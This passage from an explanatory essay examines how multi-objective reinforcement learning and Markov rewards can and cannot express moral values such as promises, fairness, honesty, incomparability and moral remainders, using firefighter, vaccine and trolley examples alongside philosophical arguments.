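promise broken: p₁ + γg₂ or p₂ + γg₁.

The two totals on each line add up to the same number, p₁ + p₂ + γ(g₁ + g₂), so no choice of the four scores can make both kept promises score higher than both broken ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure. An agent has two actions in each of two states, and its task is to take each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and the other two take the same action in both states. Any Markov reward that makes the first two optimal also makes the other two optimal. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so every alignment function is a Markov reward.

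Their general theorem covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of paths of a fixed length. For each kind, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. But in an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express every set of acceptable policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore overstates the result for acceptable policies by presenting it as if every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward can express.

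Even so, such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A modeller who can list the acceptable protocols could run this algorithm before trying to write step scores.

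*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the condition that the promise violates, called temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. Going to flat 1 is better than going to flat 2 after a promise to flat 1, but worse after a promise to flat 2, so one of the two factors would have to be negative. The paper proves that a Markov reward can represent preferences over probability distributions of finite histories if and only if the preferences satisfy this condition and the four standard axioms of expected utility. The theorem even allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, which the alignment formula does not.

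Recording the promise solves this. A reward machine does so with a small set of memory states that change when certain events occur and help determine the reward. Here it needs three: no promise, promised flat 1 and promised flat 2. Going to flat 1 then scores +1 for trustworthiness in one memory state and −1 in another. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses an office example in which an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing sub-tasks in the right order.

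Pairing each state of the world with a memory state produces a larger world that is still ordinary, so the equivalence theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues applies to it. The theorem then covers protocols that depend on the memory state, such as "Go to the flat you promised", which is not a protocol in the original world.

### Taking turns

Fairness can depend on a whole sequence of decisions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. In the other, each country receives 10,000 a month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but the first plan leaves B without any for the first two months.

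Step scores cannot express a general preference for taking turns. Suppose there are four single deliveries, and that a delivery scores a for fairness if it goes to A and b if it goes to B. Subtracting the discounted totals gives

ABAB − AABB = γ(1 − γ)(b − a)

BABA − BBAA = γ(1 − γ)(a − b).

If one difference is positive, the other is negative, so the scores can favour taking turns when A goes first or when B goes first, but not in both cases.

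Memory helps here too, and Alamdari and colleagues proved exactly when a finite memory is enough. They describe each history by a vector of how well each party has done so far. A finite memory can track this vector if and only if the vector takes finitely many values and a finite-state machine can recognise the histories that lead to each value. A record of who received the last delivery meets this condition, but a running total that can grow forever does not. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) explains that a similar limit makes ordinary reward machines unsuitable for counting, and offers a richer kind of machine. The totals in a four-month vaccine programme are bounded, so a finite memory is enough.

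Because a large memory slows learning, Alamdari and colleagues had their program reuse each experience by working out what would have happened if its memory had held something else. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, it learned to distribute doughnuts more fairly than the other learning programs they tested.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually reducing the weight of past benefits, a compromise between ignoring the past and remembering all of it. For example, a program could halve its record before each delivery, then add 1 if the delivery goes to A and subtract 1 if it goes to B. The record stays between −2 and +2 no matter how long the deliveries continue, so the program can round it to a manageable number of levels. But a country that missed out long ago gradually loses its claim to compensation.

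The equivalence theorem still holds under all these remedies if the memory is finite. With an unbounded count, alignment still equals 1 − γ times the return, but there are infinitely many states, so Pareto value iteration can no longer store a set of vectors for each state.

### Never deceiving

Suppose an honest statement scores +1 for honesty, a lie −1 and silence 0, with γ = 0.9. An adviser who lies once at the start and is honest ever after has an alignment of

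0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 × (−1 + 9) = 0.8.

Another adviser never lies but speaks only at every other step, starting with the first. Its alignment is only 0.53. The sum lets later honesty make up for the other adviser's lie, which is wrong if the value means never deceiving anyone.

If honest statements score 0, they can no longer compensate for a lie. The adviser who lied once now has a total of −0.1 and the other has 0. A protocol reaches 0 only if it has no chance of leading to a lie. The equivalence theorem still holds because only the scores have changed.

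With the new scores, the total still depends on how many lies the adviser tells, and later lies count for less. If all that matters is whether the adviser ever lies, the state must record whether a lie has already occurred, so that only the first one scores −1. Without discounting, the expected total is then minus the probability of ever lying. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes objectives of this type in its comparison. These objectives use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about whole paths, such as "the agent never lies", and rank policies by the probability that the statement comes true. The equivalence theorem requires γ below 1, so this probability needs an undiscounted version of the theorem.

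An organisation can then make honesty a constraint by considering only protocols that score 0 on it and choosing among them by the other values. This constraint is compatible with the equivalence theorem because it only restricts which return vectors are acceptable, but whether honesty deserves such absolute protection is a moral question.

The choice of scores for the constraint matters. Suppose the organisation keeps the original scores and requires an average honesty of at least 0. The scores for proximity and honesty, in that order, are (0.2, 0) for plan A, (0.8, −0.5) for plan B and (0, 0.5) for plan C. A ranks above B because B breaks the constraint. But a coin toss between B and C averages (0.4, 0), which satisfies the constraint because C's honesty makes up for B's lies. A coin toss between A and C averages (0.1, 0.25), which also satisfies it, but the toss that includes B now ranks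 higher because its proximity score is higher. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constraints can violate independence, one of the standard axioms.

A constraint generally cannot be turned into a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, considered rules that order policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They proved that if a single Markov reward orders all policies the same way as such a rule, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. Strict rankings, maximin, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, and therefore cannot be expressed as any single Markov reward, except in trivial cases such as a minimum that every policy meets.

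The result concerns the order of all policies. Finding a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal is much easier, and Skalse and Abate show that it is always possible for a deterministic policy without memory. This is why the weights discussed earlier could reproduce the best policies under a strict ranking. The theorem gives a reason to keep the rewards separate, as the construction of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does.

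### What an agent could or would have done

Some values depend on what an agent could do, but an ordinary reward scores only what it actually does. Skalse and Abate give the example of the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Similarly, fire crews keep an escape route open even if they never use it.

Skalse and Abate proved that, for any one environment, some ordinary reward orders the policies in the same way as such an instruction. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on the environment. The construction assumes that the modeller already has a map of the world and can use it to score states by whether they have a way out. The equivalence theorem then applies, but the modeller has to redo the scores for a building with different stairs.

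A person's character also includes what they would do in situations they never face. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, treat virtues as stable habits of a whole policy that persist when incentives or partners change. Suppose two advisers never get a chance to profit from a lie, but one would lie if given the chance. Their paths are identical, so they have the same alignment with honesty. Abel and colleagues give a formal example with two policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches. No reward can separate these policies when they start from the usual state. An organisation could start a simulation in a state where lying is profitable, and the theorem would apply there as well.

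### Bigger fires earn more

Adding up scores also makes the total depend on how much work there is to do. In the firefighter model, containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism at each step and lowers the fire by one level. With γ = 0.7, the discounted totals are

fire at level 3: 0.8 + 0.56 + 0.392 = 1.752

fire at level 1: 0.8.

Multiplying by 0.3 gives alignments of 0.53 and 0.24, although the crew's work is equally professional in both cases. The plain average for finite paths is 0.8 for both, because it leaves out the neutral steps after the fire.

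This can distort the choice between policies that differ in length, though it does no harm when every policy faces the same fire and takes the same number of steps. In an empty building with the equipment ready, a crew could suppress a level-3 fire once and then contain what is left, for a total of 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16, which is 0.592 less than the total for containing it three times. Only 0.2 of this gap comes from the lower score for suppression, and the other 0.392 comes from a third step that the faster crew did not need.

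Subtracting 0.8 from the professionalism score of every step before the fire is out would remove this part of the gap. Containment would then total 0 for a fire of any size, and the faster plan would total −0.2. The equivalence theorem would still hold for the new scores, but preparing equipment would drop from 0.5 to −0.3, so the modeller would have to decide whether preparation falls short of professionalism. If no path ever ended, subtracting a constant from every step would lower all policies' totals equally and leave the differences between them unchanged. Using the undiscounted average of a path's scores would also remove the effect of length, but the theorem would no longer apply because that average is not a discounted sum.

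The distortion gets worse if the agent can affect how much work there is. Fires never grow in the published model, but suppose a modeller added an idle action that scores 0 and lets a fire grow from level 1 to level 3. Waiting and then containing the fire would earn 0.7 × 1.752 = 1.23, compared with 0.8 for containing it at once. The existing penalty for fighting a fire that is already out would not prevent this, so the idle action would have to score about −0.43 or lower.

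The effect also matters when a fire service assesses trainees. A trainee who happened to face larger fires could appear more professional than an equally careful colleague. It would be fairer to compare each trainee with the best protocol for the same fire.

### Caution about uncertain totals

People may prefer a moderate total they can count on to a gamble with a higher average, as with the sure plan and the coin flip. Economists usually model this caution by applying a function such as a logarithm to the total, so that each further gain counts for less.

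Skalse and Abate proved that a modeller cannot build the curve into the step scores if γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one reward's total is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. This relation is linear, so it cannot produce the curve. The theorem considers all sequences, including ones that cannot occur in a particular world. Exceptions are possible if only one path leads to each state, because the state then identifies everything that happened before.

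The equivalence theorem no longer applies if we transform a path's total score with a nonlinear function, because alignment is then not a fixed multiple of the return. Adding the running total to the state can make the reward Markov again, and the theorem then applies to the expanded MDP.

### One discount rate for every value

The construction uses the same γ for all values, but values can differ in how urgent they are. Residents in a burning building need help within minutes, while the benefits of professional habits build up over years.

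*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the difficulty using an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play scores 0.5 for play, which has a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work scores 0.3 for work, which has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
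| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. By repeating this every day, it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that no combined preference over several objectives can always meet three conditions. It must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, it must be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and the agent must still agree with its plan after carrying out the first step. This impossibility theorem allows the objectives to have any discount factors, but it assumes that each objective can influence the combined preference and that there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The proof shows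 that the combined discount factor would have to equal that of each objective, so the problem disappears when all the objectives have the same discount factor.

Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. On the first day, playing gains 0.5 and delaying work loses 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing would then gain 0.25 and delaying work would lose 0.27, so the agent works, as planned. Tracking the weights adds only one number per objective to the state.

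The equivalence theorem still holds when each value has its own discount factor. Each value's alignment becomes its return multiplied by its own 1 − γ, which is positive, so the same policies are undominated. However, any weights on the values need adjusting because the multipliers now differ.

A randomised policy without memory can match the return vector of any other policy when all the values share a discount factor, but it may not when they have separate ones. For example, an agent that plays with probability 0.1 every day gets 0.1 for play and 2.7 for work. Playing on the first day and working every day after that gives 0.5 and 2.7, which is better for play and equal for work. But the agent has to remember that it has already played, so a search limited to policies without memory would miss this option.

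With the shifting weights, the first day's preferences also control the entire future. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work is less than 0.3% of its original level, even if people now care more about play. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of old weights fade. In an example where people gradually come to value occasional play, an agent with a fading factor of 0.9 plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan scores 3.105 under the first day's preferences, only slightly less than the maximum of 3.2.

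## What a vector of scores leaves out of moral conflict

Separate scores can leave two policies unranked, and some philosophers hold that the options in real choices are sometimes unranked too. Joseph Raz gives the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of this small-improvement argument. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good.

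Return vectors can follow the same pattern. Let (1, 0) stand for the legal career, (0, 1) for the musical one and (1.1, 0) for the improved legal career. The improved legal career dominates the original one, but neither it nor the musical career dominates the other. Fixed weights cannot reproduce this pattern, because unequal weights rank one of the original careers above the other, while equal weights make those two tie and put the improved legal career above the musical one.

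### How much should stay unranked

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two options incomparable if nothing positive can be said about how they rank. Incommensurability does not imply incomparability, since people can rank things without a unit. A vector works well for incommensurable values because dominance compares options on each value separately.

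Each component still needs a single unit, which can hide a conflict within one value. Chang mentions the view that even pleasure has distinct aspects, such as the rush of hearing good news and the slow enjoyment of an afternoon on the beach. The fire brigade's value of proximity also covers both knowing the district and understanding how a fire affects its people. Giving proximity one score fixes how much of one aspect makes up for a loss in the other. A modeller can split the value into two components, which usually makes the front larger.

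Dominance also fails to rank some pairs that hardly anyone would find difficult to choose between. Full preparation at the door had a return vector of (1.0, 0.3), and the quick equipment check had (0.99, 0.9). Neither dominates the other, although the check is only 0.01 lower on the first objective and is 0.6 higher on the second.

A useful compromise is to allow a range of weights and count one policy as better only if it has the higher total under every weight in the range. Suppose the second value has a weight of 1 and the first has a weight between 0.5 and 2. The total for (1, 0) is then between 0.5 and 2, and the total for (0, 1) is 1, so the pair stays unranked. The small improvement to (1.1, 0) gives a total between 0.55 and 2.2, which still leaves the pair unranked. An improvement to (2.5, 0) gives a total of at least 1.25, so it ranks above (0, 1). The quick check ranks above full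 preparation under the same range of weights, because full preparation has the higher total only if professionalism has more than 60 times the weight of proximity.

Philosophers would interpret such a range differently. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which option is better. On this view, each weight in the range is one way to make the word precise. Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. In Chang's example, Michelangelo heads a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If such a small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they do not seem exactly equal,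 so Chang concludes that they are on a par. A brigade could use the range on either view, but someone would have to decide where it ends.

### Incomparable, equal or not yet compared

Two policies may be unranked because they are incomparable, because they are equally good, or because nobody has compared them yet. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that Pareto optimisation cannot distinguish incommensurability from equality. For example, someone who considers the vectors (7, 2) and (6, 3) equally good would prefer (7.1, 2) to (6, 3), while someone who finds them incomparable might not. Pareto dominance leaves (6, 3) unranked against both (7, 2) and (7.1, 2), so it does not capture this difference.

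Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat gaps in the ranking as unfinished comparisons, because the function they assume for combining the scores would make any option better than, worse than or equal to any other. Sierra and colleagues had earlier written in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values". *The Specification Trap* (2025) builds on Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. It objects that multi-objective methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it".

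However, an organisation can choose a policy without measuring its values on one scale. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice only needs to be no worse than any alternative, and every policy on the front meets this condition. Chang finds this too permissive. She thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, and parity would be such a relation.

Sen's standard can also lead people to a worse policy through a series of switches. Suppose a brigade follows (1, 0), switches to (0, 1), and later switches to (0.9, 0). Each switch is between two unranked policies, but the brigade ends up with a policy that its original one dominates. This can happen when a brigade compares only its current policy with the latest proposal. Computing the whole front avoids it, since (0.9, 0) is not on the front. Broome answers that choosing (0, 1) over (1, 0) also means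 rejecting anything worse than (1, 0), unless the brigade disowns its earlier decision. Chang answers that people can commit themselves to one of two options on a par, which gives them a new reason to stick to it.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang proposes that AI systems should recognise hard choices and hand them to people, because forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value. Giving decision-makers a Pareto front partly does this, but the front mixes hard choices with easy ones. The brigade would need a separate record of the comparisons that people had tried and failed to settle.

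Researchers seldom record when people find two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preference data, which makes people choose every time and doesn't let them answer "incomparable". This can make a rational person look inconsistent. Someone who finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) incomparable may pick each half the time, and a program that treats inconsistency as noise will infer equal weights. Allowing the answer "equal" does not solve this, because a small improvement to one of two equal options should settle the choice, but it may not settle a choice between incomparable ones.

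### Forbidden actions

A very low score on one value is never enough to make a policy dominated. If only one policy achieves the highest possible score for proximity, it is undominated even if it scores −1 on every other value. The firefighting protocol with an alignment of (0.48, 0.74) begins with an evacuation that injures the firefighter, but the injury cannot be seen from those two scores.

The best reply is to remove forbidden actions before computing the front. For instance, a brigade could ban every action that would injure the firefighter. The equivalence theorem still applies to the smaller world. With the printed scores and a fire that starts at level 3, this ban lowers the highest possible alignment with proximity from 0.752 to 0.620. The best remaining plan for proximity contains the fire once, evacuates all four residents, and then contains and suppresses the rest of the fire.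 Its alignment with professionalism is 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the best plan for proximity without the ban.

The ban has to come from outside the vector, and someone has to decide what, if anything, can override it. Chang describes an extreme view, in which a duty not to lie outweighs any benefit, and a moderate view, in which a large enough benefit, such as preventing a nuclear holocaust, can outweigh the duty. A norm applies to a particular state, so it can include a threshold. For example, a brigade might forbid unprotected entry only if fewer than three residents are inside.

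Bans fail when they forbid every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will. A protocol that forbids choosing either child and also forbids refusing gives all three options a probability of 0, but the probabilities must add up to 1.

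Without the ban, the two ways of saving a child tie because both get the same score for protecting life. The vector shows no conflict because the conflict is within a single value. Philosophers who deny that there are genuine dilemmas would accept the tie. They think the mother ought to save one child or the other and does no wrong by saving either. Their opponents think she fails morally whatever she does, which a tie cannot represent.

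### After a value has lost

A value that someone rightly gives up may still require a response afterwards. Philosophers call this moral residue or a moral remainder. In Jean-Paul Sartre's well-known case, a student must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who has no other consolation. Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus are the best-known defenders of an argument that people in such cases do wrong whichever option they choose. According to the argument, they will appropriately feel guilty about the option they reject, and guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong.

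Critics dispute both premises. The appropriate feeling may be regret, which does not require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain without having done anything wrong. Guilt may also be understandable in someone blameless, such as a careful driver who kills a child who sledges into the road. So the feelings alone do not prove that genuine dilemmas exist. They also do not prove that the options are incomparable, since a person who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream can still miss the chocolate.

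Both sides of the dispute can agree that the agent may still owe something. W. D. Ross argued that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they promised.

A vector of scores shows more of the loss than a single total does. The cautious firefighting protocol has an alignment of 0.12 with proximity, which is 0.63 below the possible 0.75. But the same shortfall can arise whether or not anyone has a claim on the crew. If two residents wait equally long but the crew had promised to reach one of them first, it owes only that resident an apology for breaking a promise.

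A modeller can add this debt to the state, as with other duties that depend on history, and reward the agent for apologising while the debt is outstanding. The penalty for the breach must exceed the reward for the apology, or the agent will break promises in order to apologise. Even so, rewarding the apology implies that it partly makes up for the breach. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for violating them. For these, it would be better to require the apology and give it a reward of 0.

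Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues (2023) that does apologise. It learns a set of undominated policies and watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of the person's preferences and switches to another policy. This is a sensible way to correct a mistake, but a moral remainder can exist without one. Ross's promise-breaker made the right decision and would make it again, yet still owes amends, even if the other person never shows displeasure.

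### Whose scores the vector contains

Sierra and colleagues labelled every preference with a value and the person who holds it. The alignment function of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keeps only the value label, so an organisation has one score for proximity, regardless of who gains or loses. The firefighter model also includes the number of residents inside but not who they are. Chang links leaving out this kind of information to John Rawls's doctrine of the separateness of persons, according to which a benefit to one person cannot compensate for another's hardship.

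To combine scores for several people and several values, one can first work out each person's overall view and then combine the people, or first work out a common score for each value and then combine the values. Suppose the apartment block is choosing between a camera outside Ana's door and an alarm for the whole corridor. Ana gives security a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, and Ben does the reverse.

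| Plan | Ana: security, privacy | Ben: security, privacy | Values first | People first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alarm | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If we combine values first, the camera scores 0.9 for Ana, who gets the security she wants, and 0.9 for Ben, who keeps his privacy. If we combine people first, the camera averages 0.5 on each value. The average weight on each value is also 0.5, so the camera's total is 0.5 and the alarm wins. Combining people first loses the information that each person does well on the value they care about most.

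With weighted sums, the two orders give the same result if everyone has the same weights. They also do if everyone has the same scores, because averaging people's totals is then the same as applying their average weights to those scores. With other rules, the order can matter even if everyone uses the same rule. If Ana and Ben both judged a plan by the lower of its two scores, the camera would get 0 by combining values first and 0.5 by combining people first.

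People may also disagree about what a value means, like the colleagues who take fairness to mean give and take in one case and an equal workload in the other. Suppose someone covers two extra shifts in return for two that another person covered last month. The first colleague might score this +1 and the second −1. The average is 0, the same score as a step that has nothing to do with fairness. Splitting "fairness" into two values keeps the disagreement visible, and each person can give the other's version a weight of zero. But the split also enlarges the front and treats the two meanings as settled, when the colleagues might have persuaded each other.

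Vamplew and colleagues consider two ways to account for individual people. The first gives each person a component for their overall satisfaction. An organisation can then protect the worst-off person, but can no longer tell which value is behind that person's dissatisfaction. The second keeps the values as components, gives each person their own function for combining them, and applies a rule for fairness between people to the results. This keeps the information about both people and values, but still assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that the organisation can compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

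They also suggest letting people vote on the undominated policies, but note that voting has well-known limitations. Suppose three policies have the vectors A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3), and each of three voters cares about a different value. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority prefers another. With two values and an odd number of voters who use weighted sums, this kind of cycle cannot occur among the corner policies. Each voter's weighted sum rises to a peak along the front and then falls, so no other corner policy can beat the median voter's favourite in a majority vote.

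### Voting among ethical theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives votes to ethical theories instead of people. Each theory scores the agent's steps, much as an alignment function does, and has a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman looked for a way to choose a single policy without assuming that the theories share a unit. They argue that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores.

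In Nash voting, each theory gets the same total number of votes and casts them strategically. In variance voting, the program computes a theory's votes for each action by taking the action's expected total score, subtracting the average over the available actions, dividing by the theory's typical spread and multiplying by the credence in that theory. The action with the most votes summed across theories wins.

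The researchers tested both on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. Utilitarianism counts all the harm, while deontology here counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing someone as especially bad. The last column below shows the calculation of the variance votes for one such decision, with ten people on the track and a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

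| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Variance vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley ranks first under neither theory, but it is the best compromise between them. Nash voting almost never chose it in the experiments, because each theory's whole voting budget went to its top-ranked action and the theory with the higher credence won.

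Variance voting has a different weakness, which also appears in the firefighter model. If professionalism and proximity have equal weight over the five corner policies of the 2026 version, the method chooses (6.7, 5.0), and doubling the proximity scale does not change this. But if (4.6, 5.4) is removed, the spreads change and the method chooses (7.6, 4.5), even though it had not chosen the removed policy. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same problem when they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose. In many cases, adding it changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

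They point out that when the spreads stay fixed, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each weight is the credence divided by the spread. The method therefore gives a rule for setting weights, but no prohibitions or moral remainders. Credences are also better suited to doubt about which theory is right than to conflict between values. A brigade may be certain that professionalism and proximity both matter and still not know what to do at the door.

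### Reasoning from rules with priorities

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, starts from reasons for action instead of scores. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge whom it could knock into the river, and people who have already fallen in and will drown without help.

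The robot reasons with default rules, which link a fact to an obligation that another rule can override. One rule says that if someone is in the water, the robot should rescue them. Another says that if someone is on the bridge, the robot should not push them in. If the robot cannot meet both obligations, it follows the one whose rule has priority. It can use a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions, to avoid pushing anyone in, and it uses a neural network that has learned how to reach people in the water to carry out the rescue. When the robot overlooks a reason, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects it, and the robot adds the missing rule or priority.

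This design can forbid an action outright, and the robot's rules can be used to explain why it left its route. The rules also apply in any situation with the same morally relevant facts, whereas weights that produce the right policy in one world may fail in another. Dargasz built a prototype that learned such rules from feedback and acted on them, and compared it with an agent that used multi-objective learning.

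The main drawback of simple priorities is that they ignore how much is at stake. A robot that always puts rescue first would push someone off the bridge for a one per cent chance of saving a swimmer. Dargasz discusses how this approach neglects consequences and their probabilities, and proposes using expected outcomes to set priorities in future versions. Ross similarly objected to fixed rankings of moral rules, because preventing a small harm may matter less than keeping an important promise. Priorities between rules also don't determine which of two drowning people to save first, because the same rule applies to both. Finally, what the robot learns depends on its judge, and a different judge could teach it never to push anyone, whatever the benefit.

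### Training a disposition

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a research agenda for training virtues in agents. They object to fixed rules, which can fail in unfamiliar situations, and to single-number rewards, which hide trade-offs. They endorse reward vectors but want to add ways of training and testing character. For example, researchers could change an agent's incentives or partners and check whether it stays honest.

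One of the methods they discuss starts with a template of virtuous behaviour and penalises the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

expected return − λ × average squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's,

where λ sets the strength of the habit. In the three-state fire without discounting, suppose the agent earns rewards only for proximity, so that going straight in earns 0.2 more than preparing first. If the template prepares first with probability 0.9, the agent's best probability is

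0.9 − 0.2 / (2λ).

This gives 0.8 for λ = 1 and 0.4 for λ = 0.2. If the advantage of going straight in rises from 0.2 to 1, an agent with λ = 1 also drops to 0.4. The habit therefore weakens as the incentive grows. The designer can prevent this by making λ very large, but then the agent learns little beyond the template.

Ghasemi and Crowley place a hard filter in front of the learned policies to remove actions that violate non-negotiable constraints. A second component then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian one according to the context. They have not tested this design. It would restore prohibitions, but someone would have to write the constraints, supply the template and train the component that chooses. They also leave open whether such agents can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward. The penalty formula does not avoid this, because λ sets the rate at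 which good character is traded off against the agent's other rewards.
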